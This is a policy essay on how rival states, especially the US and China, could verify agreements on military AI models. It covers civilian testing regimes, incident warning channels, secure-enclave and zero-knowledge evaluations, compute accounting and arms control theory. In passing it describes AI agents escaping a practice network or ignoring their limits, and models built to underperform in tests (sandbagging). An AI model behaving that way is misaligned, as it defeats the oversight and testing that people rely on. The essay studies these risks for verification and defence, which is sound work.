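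It is difficult to decide which models count as civilian. A commercial model running on a classified network is civilian under the authors' definition, because a company built it. But elsewhere they say the distinction depends on the context in which people use the technology, which would make that copy military. A treaty would have to choose between a rule based on who built the model, which would cover much more of what armed forces now use, and one based on use, which would let a government take a copy out of the regime just by putting it to military work.

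### What civilian tests would cover

Civilian-only testing would still cover commercial models that armed forces buy. Suppose an evaluation finds that a new commercial model sometimes ignores limits on what it may do, and the developer fixes the fault before release. Any defence ministry that later buys the model gets the corrected version. Rival states are also safer if that ministry's software stays within its limits.

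The same overlap makes it harder to persuade governments to accept the plan. The plan is meant to leave military capabilities alone, but testing the commercial weights reveals some of them anyway. The White House's request in September to keep new American models from British testers shows how sensitive even commercial models can be. Certification would avoid sending models abroad, but a government might still be reluctant to share its own regulator's results.

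A civilian regime would not cover what armed forces do to a model after buying it. Trager and colleagues note that systems built on top of an existing model can transform its capabilities and therefore need regulation. Under their plan, a start-up that turned a licensed model into a powerful hacking tool could need approval, but a military cyber command that did the same would not.

The trade bans would give governments some reason not to relabel a civilian project as military. A company that took its best model out of the regime could lose access to the certified markets, a serious loss for a product with many foreign customers. But the bans would not deter a state from hiding a model it never intended to sell. A government could even license the commercial version, keep the export income and develop a separate military version in secret.

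Negotiators could reduce the problem with a rule that a licensed model stays in the regime no matter who acquires it later. The rule would stop a government from withdrawing a model just before an evaluation, but it would not cover a new model that the ministry trained itself.

Data centres raise a similar problem. ICT4Peace (2026) cautions that most proposals for governing AI, including its own, assume that the infrastructure stays civilian and identifiable. It notes that military operations have already involved commercial cloud services. If a defence ministry rents part of a commercial data centre and the agreement exempts that part, the civilian regulator can no longer account for all the compute in the building.

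Outsiders may not know what rules apply to the exempt models. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) left defence out of its survey, explaining that governments often regulate it through unpublished documents and that a researcher cannot distinguish a secret rule from one that does not exist. A rival government relying on public documents also could not tell whether a defence ministry tested its models thoroughly or not at all.

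Finally, the plan relies on trade to bring states in, but the United States already restricts the most valuable goods for other reasons. On 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department further tightened China's access to advanced chips, including those in overseas data centres where Chinese companies rent computing power. The best chip China can buy under licence is Nvidia's second-tier H200, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent says China has ordered few of them (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). President Trump has said he would accept selling China no chips at all, although he also sees a downside (KJZZ, *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results*, 2026).

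Trager and colleagues partly foresaw this problem, since they expected certification to be necessary for buying chips but probably not sufficient. If the United States keeps its chip restrictions whatever China does, it cannot offer China chips as a reward for joining. China would still have a reason to seek certification if it wanted to sell AI products in participating countries, but that is a weaker incentive than the original plan offered.

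### Warnings instead of tests

Some proposals avoid inspection and rely instead on confidence-building measures, which are voluntary steps that make rivals more transparent to each other without limiting what they build. In *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, Erica Lonergan (2026), a scholar of military technology, uses this idea to assess the new American-Chinese arrangements. They would not restrain either country's AI, shift the balance between the two or include any means of verification, so she does not consider them arms control. She judges them by whether they make an accidental conflict less likely.

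Both governments have a reason to try. Lonergan describes AI as central to their rivalry, but also finds that both worry about its influence on decisions to use nuclear weapons. In 2021 China's official position paper on military AI warned of strategic miscalculation, lost trust and escalating conflicts. A government can share those concerns and still want the best military models, so it can accept a warning system while rejecting limits on its own programme.

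Voluntary measures can survive a serious crisis. After Russia invaded Ukraine, it continued to send the United States information about missile launches under a Cold War arrangement. Shoker, Reddie and colleagues (2024), in *New Tools Are Needed to Address the Risks Posed by AI-Military Integration*, treat this exchange as a precedent for AI. They suggest that governments test their own military models and share some of the results without sharing the models themselves.

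Such an exchange could cover the results of evaluations and of red teaming, in which people try to make a model cause harm and may discover abilities or faults its developers did not expect. Shoker and colleagues argue that sharing these results would show other governments what a model does while revealing little about how its developers built it. They point out that without tests, states could exaggerate or understate their AI capabilities.

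The first participants would be the countries that signed the 2023 US declaration on responsible military AI. They could exchange test results or hold private red-team exercises, where visitors would watch a model respond under controlled conditions. With enough trust, they could later share their testers' prompts and answer questions about their data sets.

Disclosing a fault early could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding. Suppose one state tells another in January that its air defence model sometimes mistakes airliners for missiles. In June the model does so again, and fighter jets take off near the border. The other state can check the explanation it now receives against the January notice. Without that notice, the same explanation might sound like an excuse.

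The January notice would also help an enemy, who could try to trigger false alarms until the operators stopped trusting the model. Governments would have more reason to disclose faults they had already fixed, but a fixed fault cannot explain a later accident. The information most useful for avoiding a war may therefore be what armed forces especially want to keep secret. An exchange could still include faults that are dangerous to both sides and hard to exploit, but each government would need to know its own models well to find them.

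Shoker and colleagues acknowledge that red teams and evaluations give only a partial view of a large model, because testers cannot try everything. They also report that even allies can be reluctant to share information about how a military capability works. Starting with the signatories of the American declaration would also leave out the most important rival, China, which responded to the declaration with its own initiative.

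### From Geneva to Shenzhen

American and Chinese leaders have preferred dialogue and broad promises to detailed test results. In November 2023 President Biden and President Xi Jinping agreed to start government talks on AI, and their officials met in Geneva in May 2024. The White House National Security Council and the State Department led the American side, which treated the talks as a specialised channel for managing risk. China seemed to see them more as a way to steady the wider relationship, much like earlier climate talks, according to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*.

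In November 2024 Biden and Xi affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". This was a clear promise about one decision, but neither side could verify it by testing a model. The promise also leaves room for AI to influence the decision. A human who has ten minutes to judge an AI system's warning of an attack formally remains in control, even without time to check the warning.

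The official AI talks then stopped. When Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, he and Xi agreed to start a new dialogue. *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (Xiao, 2026) called the gap of more than two years remarkable, given the pace of AI development and the growing number of incidents. Xiao, deputy director of a security research centre at Tsinghua University, favours practical cooperation alongside competition.

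The United States made its proposal for incident warnings in September, when Bessent met Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York shortly before Xi's visit to Washington. Bessent wanted the two leading AI powers to become more transparent. Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment, quoted by ThePrint, said China was concerned about whether the United States regulated its most advanced models enough. He thought both sides wanted to be able to manage a cross-border crisis. Samm Sacks of New America expected limited results but thought that sharing observations of AI incidents would be an important start.

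At the summit, Trump and Xi agreed to create a communication channel for AI incidents, according to the White House account in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). The White House also announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", named after the Trump administration's preferred term for AI, and said it would meet by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). The Chinese account, as Lonergan quotes it, was more general. China said the two countries could continue their dialogue and jointly prevent misuse, and that AI must remain under human control.

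Bessent went further in a speech to the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York on 10 November, saying he expected the two countries to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state news agency Sputnik, quotes him as saying that the work had begun with the establishment of the dialogue.

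Exchanging testing practices is much less demanding than exchanging results. American and Chinese officials could compare ways of measuring a model's hacking ability without revealing how any model scored. If both sides later used similar methods, they would understand each other's claims better. But neither would learn whether the other had tested its military models.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI. He also gave a narrower version, that no major military operation should start without a human being involved. If a general approved an operation and an AI system then chose the targets, that could satisfy the narrower version but might violate the broader one.

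China's state news agency, Xinhua, said Xi had told Trump that their countries should work together to prevent AI security risks and keep AI under human control, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). That statement does not mention military decisions. The Chinese account of the meeting also promised greater cooperation on AI, but Washington had not published its own when NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War* appeared. Without a shared text, it is hard to know what the two leaders agreed about military uses of AI.

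After meeting Xi, Trump said that minimal safeguards would be positive but that the two had not discussed definitions, the Czech news site iDNES.cz reported in *Americký prezident Donald Trump se svým čínským protějškem Si Ťin-pchingem hovořil*. On 20 November he announced that the United States and China would create "joint guardrails", although in September he had been reluctant to add any. An NPR report carried by KJZZ noted that he did not say what the guardrails would contain, when negotiations would take place or how the rules would apply.

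It is unclear whether officials held the separate exchange that the White House had promised by November. Bessent had said the Shenzhen summit would advance the dialogue, but accounts of the summit describe the leaders' conversation and do not mention a meeting of experts.

Other disputes between the two governments could also disrupt the channel. Days before the summit, China threatened countermeasures against the new American chip restrictions. Shoker and colleagues observe that a state can withdraw from a confidence-building measure to protest against a competitor's behaviour. A dispute over chips could therefore interrupt incident warnings even if both governments still considered them useful.

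### When a state would report its own failure

A warning system needs no inspection, but it relies on the state with the secret to report its own accidents. Suppose a military hacking agent leaves its practice network and enters the computers of a foreign port. If the port's operators notice, their government may think it is under attack. The state that owns the agent then has a strong reason to call, explain the accident and help stop the agent. It could say which computers are affected and what the remedy is without describing the model in any detail.

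If a state's AI agent accidentally breaks into a port's network and nobody at the port notices, the state has much less reason to give a warning. A warning would reveal that the agent exists and that it can break into such a network. It might also lead the port to repair a weakness that the state's intelligence service would like to use. The state could instead shut the agent down and keep the accident secret. A rival that receives no warnings therefore cannot tell whether there have been no accidents or only unreported ones.

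Missile launch notifications are easier to check because satellites can detect many launches, so each side can sometimes notice when the other fails to send one. An AI failure inside a classified network may leave nothing for outsiders to see. Even when a warning arrives, the recipient has to judge whether it is honest, since a state could break into a foreign network on purpose and call it an accident. A claim of accident would be more believable if the state had reported the same fault earlier, but that would have meant disclosing a weakness in a secret system before anything went wrong.

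The two governments may also disagree about what counts as an incident. According to Lonergan, China sees AI as a possible threat to the ruling party as well as to international security. Beijing might want a warning if an American model began to spread political messages in China, while Washington might not consider that a security incident. Bessent complains about "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks. Washington might want to raise those attacks through the channel, but Beijing might take this as an accusation.

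A short agreed list of events that require a warning would help. It could include any unauthorised entry by an AI agent into another country's networks, whether a company or an army runs the agent. A state could still conceal an intrusion that nobody had noticed, but it could no longer claim that its military systems were outside the agreement. Public accounts of the American-Chinese channel do not specify whether the two armed forces would have to use it. If only civilian agencies have to, the channel may not cover the accidents that a rival is most likely to mistake for an attack.

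## The case for testing military models without revealing their secrets

Under either a warning channel or a civilian testing regime, a state must still guess what its rival's military models can do. Other proposals would include those models in an agreement and protect them through confidential testing. As Lawfare explains the basic idea, one party runs agreed code on its private data, and the other sees only the result and evidence that the right code ran on the right data.

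Few of the researchers who develop these methods write mainly about armed forces, and most have in mind any frontier model whose owner wants to keep it secret. *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper by Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), does list military limits among the rules that states could check. The case for covering military models is that if a test can protect a company's most valuable product from a competitor, a stronger version might protect a defence ministry's model from a rival state.

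### One test from start to finish

Suppose two rival states agree that no AI agent may work unsupervised on a military network if it can attack a power grid on its own. One state, the host, declares a military model. The other, the tester, wants to know whether the restriction applies to that model.

The two sides first write down the question and the permitted output. The question might be whether the model succeeds in at least three of ten attempts at a simulated attack, with a named set of tools and a fixed amount of compute for each attempt. The only output would be yes or no. The host would refuse to release records of the attempts, because they would show which kinds of flaw the model looks for.

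Next, the host commits to its weights so that it cannot swap in another model later. It uses a cryptographic hash function, which turns a file of any size into a short string of fixed length, called a hash (256 bits for SHA-256, a common function). Changing a single number in the weights produces a completely different hash. Nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same hash, or to work back from a hash to an unknown file. The tester can therefore keep the hash as a fingerprint of a model it has never seen.

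A hash of the weights alone would reveal whether the military model was an unaltered copy of a model with published weights, because the tester could hash the published weights and compare the results. To prevent this, the host combines the weights *w* with a long random number *r* before hashing them, which gives the commitment *c* = H(*w*, *r*). The tester cannot reproduce *c* without *r*. During the test, the hardware receives both *w* and *r*, recomputes the hash and stops if the result differs from *c*.

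The choice of hardware is harder, because the host could read the questions and fake the result if the test ran on its own ordinary computers, and the tester could copy the weights if it ran on the tester's. Trask, Messing and colleagues avoid this choice in *Double Blind Evals* (2026) by using a secure enclave, a protected environment on a chip that encrypts everything in its memory. The chip creates the encryption key when the enclave starts and destroys it when the enclave stops, so even the owner of the computer cannot read what is inside.

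An enclave also lets each side check what software it runs without taking the other's word for it. The manufacturer burns secret numbers into each chip, which uses them to sign messages, and publishes certificates that let anyone verify the signatures. Before sending any data, each side requests a signed report containing hashes of the enclave's software, a procedure called attestation. The request includes a fresh random number so that nobody can pass off an old report as new. Almost all of the software is open source, and anyone who rebuilds it from the source gets an identical file with the same hash.

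If every hash matches, the host sends in the weights and the tester sends in the questions, both over encrypted connections. The software runs the ten attempts, counts the successes, releases the one agreed word and shuts down.

Both sides may also have secrets in their code, such as the host's elicitation techniques. Trask and colleagues let each side black out parts of its code before the other reviews it. The hidden parts may call only functions from an approved list, none of which can send data out of the enclave. The host could then use its techniques in the test without showing them to the tester.

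After the test, the tester needs to know that the host is deploying the same model. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* proposes checking that the weights and code in the enclave match those in deployment. In the example, the tester could ask at unpredictable times for a signed report from the host's military network and check that the model running there matches *c*. Further training would change the weights and break the match, so the parties would need a rule about which changes require a new test. They would need another rule for tools, because a new tool can make a model more capable without changing its weights.

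This procedure addresses several of the officials' objections to foreign testing. Because the tester never sees the model's answers, it cannot use them to copy the model or study how the model fails. The host also cannot prepare its next model for the questions, since it never sees them. But the tester still learns the result, and for some military models the result alone is sensitive.

### Trials with enclaves

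The nonprofit OpenMined tried a version of this test in 2024 with Anthropic and the UK's AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute). *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (Beers and Toner, 2025) reports that the evaluation took under two hours once the model and the questions were in the enclave. Each side could veto any computation. But neither side had a real secret at stake, because the model was GPT-2, which OpenAI had published in 2019, and the institute used five rows of a public set of biology questions.

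A trial described in November 2026 involved real secrets on both sides. Google supplied Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a commercial model whose weights it keeps private. MLCommons, which develops AI benchmarks, and AVERI, an AI auditing institute, tested it with unpublished questions from the AILuminate safety benchmark. Singapore's AI Safety Institute tested it with private prompts designed to draw out content that would be harmful in Singapore. The model ran in an enclave on an Nvidia H100 chip in Google's cloud. Citing an earlier measurement, Trask and colleagues put the computing overhead at less than 5 percent. They believe this was the first use of the technology to test one organisation's "frontier-class" model on another's closed benchmark while keeping each secret from the other organisation.

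The trial shows that the procedure works between organisations that want it to work. Most of the paper's authors work for Google or for OpenMined, which makes the software. Flash Lite is also the lightest model in a family Google released in 2025, well short of the frontier at the end of 2026. The largest models need many chips working together. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues noted in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (April 2025) that secure enclaves on AI chips did not yet support this, although Nvidia had suggested its next generation would.

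Rival states would find it harder to trust the chips. According to Trask and colleagues, an enclave protects its users as long as the cloud provider and the chip manufacturer do not collude against them. In the trial, Google owned both the model and the cloud, so the evaluators had to trust that no chip maker would help it read their questions. In a test between the United States and China, the chips might well be American. Chinese officials would have to trust that no US agency could read the enclave's memory or forge its reports. They could not check this by inspecting the software, because its lowest layers are closed source and outsiders cannot rebuild them. American officials would have the same worry about Chinese chips.

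### Proofs that need no trusted chip

Cryptography offers a way to test a model without trusting a chip maker. A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Here, the statement could be that the weights behind commitment *c* produce a certain answer to a certain question.

A model computes its answer through a long series of additions, multiplications and a few other operations. The host runs the model on its own computers and turns the record of this calculation into equations that all hold only if every step was correct. The tester checks random combinations of these equations rather than each one, and a host that had changed a step would almost certainly fail. Further cryptography hides the weights during the check. *NanoZK* (2026) produces a separate proof for each layer of the model. Short hashes link each layer's output to the next layer's input,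 and the tester checks that the commitment to the weights matches the model the host announced.

Dong, in *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, published by Tsinghua University's security research centre, writes that modern cryptography can already prove to outsiders that something happened without revealing a model's weights or data. This is true, but the computation required depends heavily on the model's size. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reports that zkLLM, a system from 2024, took 388 seconds to prove one run of Llama-2-7B, a model with 7 billion weights. Checking the proof took 2.4 seconds.

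Newer systems are much faster. *Sable* (2026) compares systems by proving time per weight per token. It gives 30.2 trillionths of a second for zkLLM on a 13-billion-weight model and 0.48 to 0.75 trillionths for its own system on a 32-billion-weight model, though better hardware explains part of the gain. A third system, FlashProve, takes 0.56 trillionths, counting only the weights the model uses for each token. At that rate, a proof for a model that uses 100 billion weights per token would take about a minute per thousand tokens. An AI agent might produce a million tokens during one simulated attack, which would take more than 15 hours to prove on similar hardware. The actual time would be longer, because part of the work grows faster than the length of the text. This might still be acceptable for a treaty test held once a year.

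Some of the fastest methods give up secrecy. *Sable* does not yet hide the weights, though FlashProve does. The protocol in *Towards Verifiable AI* lets the verifier check a proof in about 12 milliseconds, but each proof contains some of the model's weights. This would not harm a company that has already published its model, but a defence ministry could not accept it, because repeated proofs might reveal more and more of the weights.

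Zero-knowledge proofs also protect the host's secrets better than the tester's, because in the form described here the host has to run the model on the questions and so sees them. An enclave hides the questions as well as the model, but both sides have to trust the chip. States might use proofs for questions they can share and enclaves for the rest.

Researchers have begun to apply similar proofs to training, which could one day let a state show how it made a model. In tests reported in *zkLLMPoT* (2026), proving a single challenge of 512 tokens took about 16 seconds for a model with 125 million weights and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion. Since developers train frontier models on trillions of tokens, a state could realistically prove only a small sample of a training run this way.

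### Checking a declared data centre

A test of one model does not show what else the host is training, so Baker and colleagues divide verification into several tasks. Verifiers have to confirm that the host produced its declared models and outputs as it claims, and that these models have the required properties. They also have to account for the rest of the computing at known data centres. Searching for undeclared data centres is a separate task.

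*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements* describes compute accounting as one way to do this. The host keeps a log of what its chips do, and the verifier checks whether the unexplained chip-hours would be enough for a forbidden training run. A data centre with 10,000 chips has 21.6 million chip-hours in 90 days. If the verifier confirms work that used 21 million of them, only 600,000 are unexplained. A secret training run that needed 5 million could not have taken place there in that period.

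The verifier can partly check such a log without reading the work itself. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) describes a proposal to send cryptographic challenges to random chips. A chip that fails to respond in time may be in use for a training run the host has not reported. The verifier learns whether the chip is in use but not what it is running.

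Other designs would check the work in more detail. Cankaya (2026), in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, proposes network taps, devices that record the data passing through the data centre's network. The host and the verifier would each repeat declared work on computers they trust, and compare the results. If both results matched what the taps recorded, the log would be correct about that work. This removes the need for a computer that both sides trust. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) pursues the same goal for all data that enters or leaves a group of chips, but does not specify which work an agreement should allow.

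These methods work better for data centres that train military models than for those that run them in wartime. A training centre has a limited number of long jobs, which the host can declare in advance. A centre that serves commanders handles a constant stream of secret questions, and an enemy could infer that an operation is near just from a record of when the centre is busy.

Researchers do not agree on how soon states could rely on such checks. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Verification for International AI Governance* finds that, under pessimistic assumptions about the technology and the politics, states could verify rules for AI in data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort. Baker and colleagues, who interviewed 18 experts, found a plausible answer to every problem they identified, but warn that a state could probably get around the technical checks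 until researchers make substantial progress. Many of the devices do not exist yet or have not gone through hostile testing.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements* suggests that giving inspectors more physical access could often make up for missing technology. That works for commercial data centres, but letting foreign inspectors into a military one would again risk exposing the secrets that confidential testing is meant to protect.

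### Guarantees built into the chips

The most ambitious design, which Petrie and colleagues call a flexible hardware-enabled guarantee (flexHEG), would put the verifier's equipment next to the AI chip. A sealed enclosure would hold the chip and a second, simpler processor that can read all the data going in and out. This guarantee processor would check claims about how the chip works and sign them. It could also combine claims from many chips into a general one, for example that the host trained a model with less than an agreed amount of compute, without revealing the exact figure.

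If someone tries to open the enclosure, the device erases its secret keys and can no longer sign anything. It could also blow fuses that permanently disable the AI chip. The design would be open source so that both rivals could examine it, and they would have to monitor its manufacture together. The processor could also enforce rules, such as halting a large training run that lacks a licence.

States could require any device running a civilian model to encrypt the model's weights before they leave the chip, and allow only approved devices to decrypt them. This could help states prove that the model is not running in military systems. If all the approved devices were in known civilian data centres, nobody could run a copy on a military network. The rule would fill a gap in the civilian-only plans, under which a government could license a commercial model and secretly give a copy to its armed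 forces.

The guarantee would cover where the model runs but not who uses it, so an officer could still send questions to the civilian data centre over the internet. The rule would also have to apply from the start of training, because encrypting the model later would not secure copies that someone had already made. The United States would probably not want to give such a guarantee for its leading models, since the Pentagon has been signing agreements to put them on its classified networks.

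Petrie and colleagues also consider guarantees about military models. An armed force that trained its own model on such chips could prove that it had used or avoided certain training methods. It might even want to prove that a model lacks a certain ability, to reassure a rival that had overestimated it.

Petrie and colleagues regard guarantees about weapons as more speculative. A drone with a guarantee processor could prove that its software includes a limit on choosing targets. But its owner might replace the processor when war breaks out, and they call preventing this a very difficult problem.

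They are confident that some version of the design is feasible, but expect early versions to be less secure and to support simpler rules. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements* estimated in 2024 that engineers could design and test one version in under two years and add it to existing chips. A state would still have to trust the device with its most secret models, and that trust would require years of attempts to break the device.

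### Limits on military compute

In *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, Fujimoto and Benz (2026) of Pacific Northwest National Laboratory in the United States suggest regulating military AI through the amount of compute it uses, which can be counted. They point out that nuclear inspectors can measure physical things such as neutrons, but nobody can yet measure whether an AI system will cause a disaster.

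Compute limits on all frontier models are contentious because they could hurt innovation, privacy and economic competitiveness. Fujimoto and Benz think that limits on military systems alone might be easier to accept. Their idea depends on the hypothesis that compute is more closely correlated with specific dangers in military AI than in AI generally. They propose experiments on how compute affects abilities such as tactical decision-making, strategic planning and the control of autonomous weapons. If the link proved strong, states could build a tamper-resistant system to monitor compute in their military AI programmes.

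The way armed forces now acquire models is a problem for this plan. A ministry that buys a commercial model and trains it further on secret documents gets a frontier model while using very little compute of its own. Negotiators could count the company's compute, but then every large commercial training run would fall under the military limit. A limit on the compute that armed forces use to run models might work better. It would restrict how many AI agents they could operate at once, but not how capable each agent was.

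Fujimoto and Benz acknowledge that transparency can expose weaknesses, and concede that persuading all the leading military powers to open their AI systems willingly currently seems impossible. They think this makes the danger more urgent. For now, their proposal is a research programme, because the evidence for a useful limit doesn't exist yet.

### Where American and Chinese proposals meet

Chinese and Western researchers have started to work on verification together. On 24 November 2026, the Safe AI Forum published *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), a paper by twelve authors from China and the West. It examines how the United States and China could turn general goals into concrete claims that each could check. The paper discusses oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based verification as complementary approaches. Judging by their names,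 these seem to rely respectively on institutions that review evidence, cryptographic proofs, and equipment in chips or data centres.

Shih and colleagues want the two countries to develop verification methods in a way that both can trust. They caution that the methods differ in maturity and need more research, testing and contact with governments and industry. The paper's abstract covers shared safety commitments and risks that cross borders but does not mention military systems. The paper is therefore evidence that Chinese and Western experts can discuss verification in detail, but not that they agree on testing military models.

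*Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) sets out a gradual path in which countries would first exchange methods and evaluate models jointly, then explore whether they could recognise each other's results. They would also explore hardware attestation and privacy-preserving audits. The official talks, which aim to exchange testing methods, are still near the beginning. Even the channel for AI incidents was not yet operating in mid-November, according to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026).

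TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reports that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor the US and Chinese leaders' understanding on human control of military AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks contains it. A confidential test of a model would not help much with monitoring. Whether a human approves an attack depends on orders, staffing and the surrounding software, and the same model weights can be used in a system with or without human approval. An agreement about what a model can do would be easier to check.

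On 28 July 2026, leading figures from all the major AI developers asked the US government to support tools that would help humanity deliberately pace automated AI development, according to Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*. Government support could pay for the hostile testing that the devices need. On their own, companies have less reason to defend a device against a foreign intelligence service when the treaty it would serve does not exist.

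### What the tester still learns, and what it cannot know

Even a yes-or-no result reveals something about a military model. In the power grid example, a tester that gets a yes knows to strengthen its grid. If the answer is no, the tester learns that the model is weaker than it may have feared, and the host could lose some of its power to deter.

Repeated tests reveal more than a single test. If the tester can choose a new threshold each time, each yes-or-no answer can halve the range of possible success rates. Leaving aside chance differences between tests, seven answers would narrow a range of 100 percentage points to less than one. The agreement would therefore have to fix the threshold and the number of tests in advance. Even then, if the answer changed from no to yes after an update, the tester would learn that the host's model had improved.

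An enclave can hide classified questions from the host, and Beers and Toner see this as a way for governments to use data they keep secret for national security. But the host then has to accept questions it cannot read. The tester could fill the test with questions about one secret weapon and use the score to find out whether the model knows about it. The host might ask a trusted third party to review the questions, but Petrie and colleagues doubt that the major powers could find one they would all trust. The tester could instead commit to the questions with a hash and reveal them after it stopped using them. That would expose a dishonest test only afterwards, and the tester could never reveal questions that contained dangerous knowledge about weapons.

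A state could also submit a model built to perform worse in tests than in use. Petrie and colleagues consider this very difficult to rule out while keeping the model's training secret.

War on the Rocks' *Proving the Negative* argues that such problems make one another worse. Each additional check may expose valuable information, while attempts to limit the exposure leave more doubt about compliance. Better AI analysis helps a verifier detect violations, but also helps it infer secrets from the same data. Domestic opponents can use the remaining doubt to demand more checks. If so, better technology would not necessarily bring the two sides closer to an agreement, because they would also have to decide how much doubt to accept.

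All of these methods start from a model or data centre that the host has declared. A state could pass a perfectly designed test on every model it declares and still have one that it hasn't declared.

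## When a hidden model makes a testing agreement not worth keeping

A testing agreement can still be useful even if a state hides a military model. The tests may improve the models that states declare, and the hidden one may be no better than those. The harm depends on what a state gains by hiding a model, how likely other states are to find it, and how much honest states have to reveal in the search. Political scientists have studied the same problem with older weapons, and their theories help show which AI agreements could last.

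### Enough access to catch cheating, but no more

Arms races are expensive, so rivals often have something to gain by agreeing to limit their weapons, yet they rarely do. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, the political scientists Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue that states often refuse to let inspectors in because an inspector who sees enough to catch cheating may also see things that would help the inspector's government in a war. For example, a visit to confirm that a base holds no banned weapons might also show how best to attack it. They find the usual explanation, that each side fears the other will cheat, incomplete because a state could prove its honesty by allowing inspections.

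An agreement therefore has to meet two requirements. The first, which Coe and Vaynman call the transparency requirement, is that the chance of detecting a violation must be high enough to deter cheating. The second, the security requirement, is that inspections must not reveal so much that the inspecting state would rather use the information, by attacking or building up its own forces, than keep the agreement. If detecting cheating takes more openness than the inspected state can safely allow, no agreement is possible.

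The two authors derive these requirements from a mathematical model of two states, A and B. In each period B can try to develop a forbidden weapon in secret, at a cost *k*. The attempt succeeds with probability λ. If it fails, A still detects it with probability τ. An agreement saves both states the costs of arming and conflict, and A can offer B up to *R*, the whole of that saving, as a reward for complying. *G* is what B gains by succeeding, compared with its position after A catches and punishes it. Leaving out the discount that the full model applies to future payoffs, an agreement can keep B honest if

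[λ + (1 − λ)τ] × *R* ≥ λ*G* − *k*

The left side is the reward B can expect to lose, either because the weapon works and everyone learns of it or because A detects a failed attempt. The right side is the expected profit from cheating. In an appendix, Coe and Vaynman show that their main results also hold when both states can arm.

In the formal model, everyone learns of B's success at once because B wants to use its new strength in bargaining. This assumption fits AI poorly, since a state with a new AI model for hacking might prefer to keep it secret for years. It would then keep both the reward and the AI model, so A would need a better chance of detection than the formula suggests.

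If inspections revealed only whether a state is complying, states could always find an acceptable agreement, however strong the temptation to cheat, because B would lose nothing by opening up as far as necessary. This is a strong theoretical argument for confidential testing, although even a yes-or-no test result reveals something about a military model.

Iraq shows what can happen when the two requirements conflict. By 1996 it had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction, but it kept obstructing inspectors, mostly at Saddam Hussein's palaces and at the security office that hid the weapons programmes and protected him. The United States was trying to overthrow him, and he feared that inspections would help it do so. American officials took the obstruction as evidence of hidden weapons. A state that turns testers away from a military data centre could likewise look guilty even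 if it had no undeclared model there.

Coe and Vaynman also find the conflict in negotiations between the world wars and during the Cold War. The arms races in their three settings make up almost 40 percent of the world's arming over two centuries, but that figure doesn't measure how much of the arming the conflict caused. Vaynman's later book argues that political uncertainty from changes of leadership or social unrest can also make an agreement possible, according to New Books Network's *Jane Vaynman, "Enemies in Agreement"* (2026).

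### An illustrative calculation

An example with invented numbers shows how the two requirements interact. Suppose a state gains 6 units if it hides a military model and nobody finds it, and loses 14 if somebody does. Let *m* be the intensity of inspection, and assume it equals the chance of finding the model. The state's expected gain from hiding is then 6(1 − *m*) − 14*m*, or 6 − 20*m*, which is positive as long as *m* is below 6/(6 + 14) = 0.3.

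Inspection also harms the honest state, because it reveals more than whether the state is complying. Let the agreement be worth 10 to each state, and let the harm from this exposure be *m* × *S*, where *m* is the intensity of inspection and *S* is the sensitivity of the inspected sites and models. With *S* = 20, states accept inspection up to *m* = 0.5, where the harm reaches 10. Any intensity between 0.3 and 0.5 both deters hiding and leaves honest states better off. With *S* = 40, states accept no more than *m* = 0.25. Hiding still has an expected gain of 1 at that intensity, so no agreement works. The same is true whenever *S* exceeds 10/0.3, or about 33.

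Changing the other numbers can bring it back, as these illustrative cases show:

| Case | Least inspection that deters hiding | Most inspection states accept | Can an agreement work? |
|---|---|---|---|
| *S* = 20 | 0.30 | 0.50 | Yes |
| *S* = 40 | 0.30 | 0.25 | No |
| *S* = 40, and discovery costs 34 instead of 14 | 0.15 | 0.25 | Yes |
| *S* = 40, and hiding gains 2 instead of 6 | 0.125 | 0.25 | Yes |
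| *S* = 40, and outside intelligence alone finds one hidden model in ten | 0.22 | 0.25 | Barely |

The example simplifies Coe and Vaynman's theory. In it, the harm from exposure grows steadily with inspection, whereas one visit to the wrong building might reveal almost everything. Both states also have the same *S*. If one state's value were 20 and the other's 40, and both had to accept the same inspections, the more sensitive state would set the limit and the agreement would fail. Coe and Vaynman expect inspections to do more harm in closed societies and at military-run sites.

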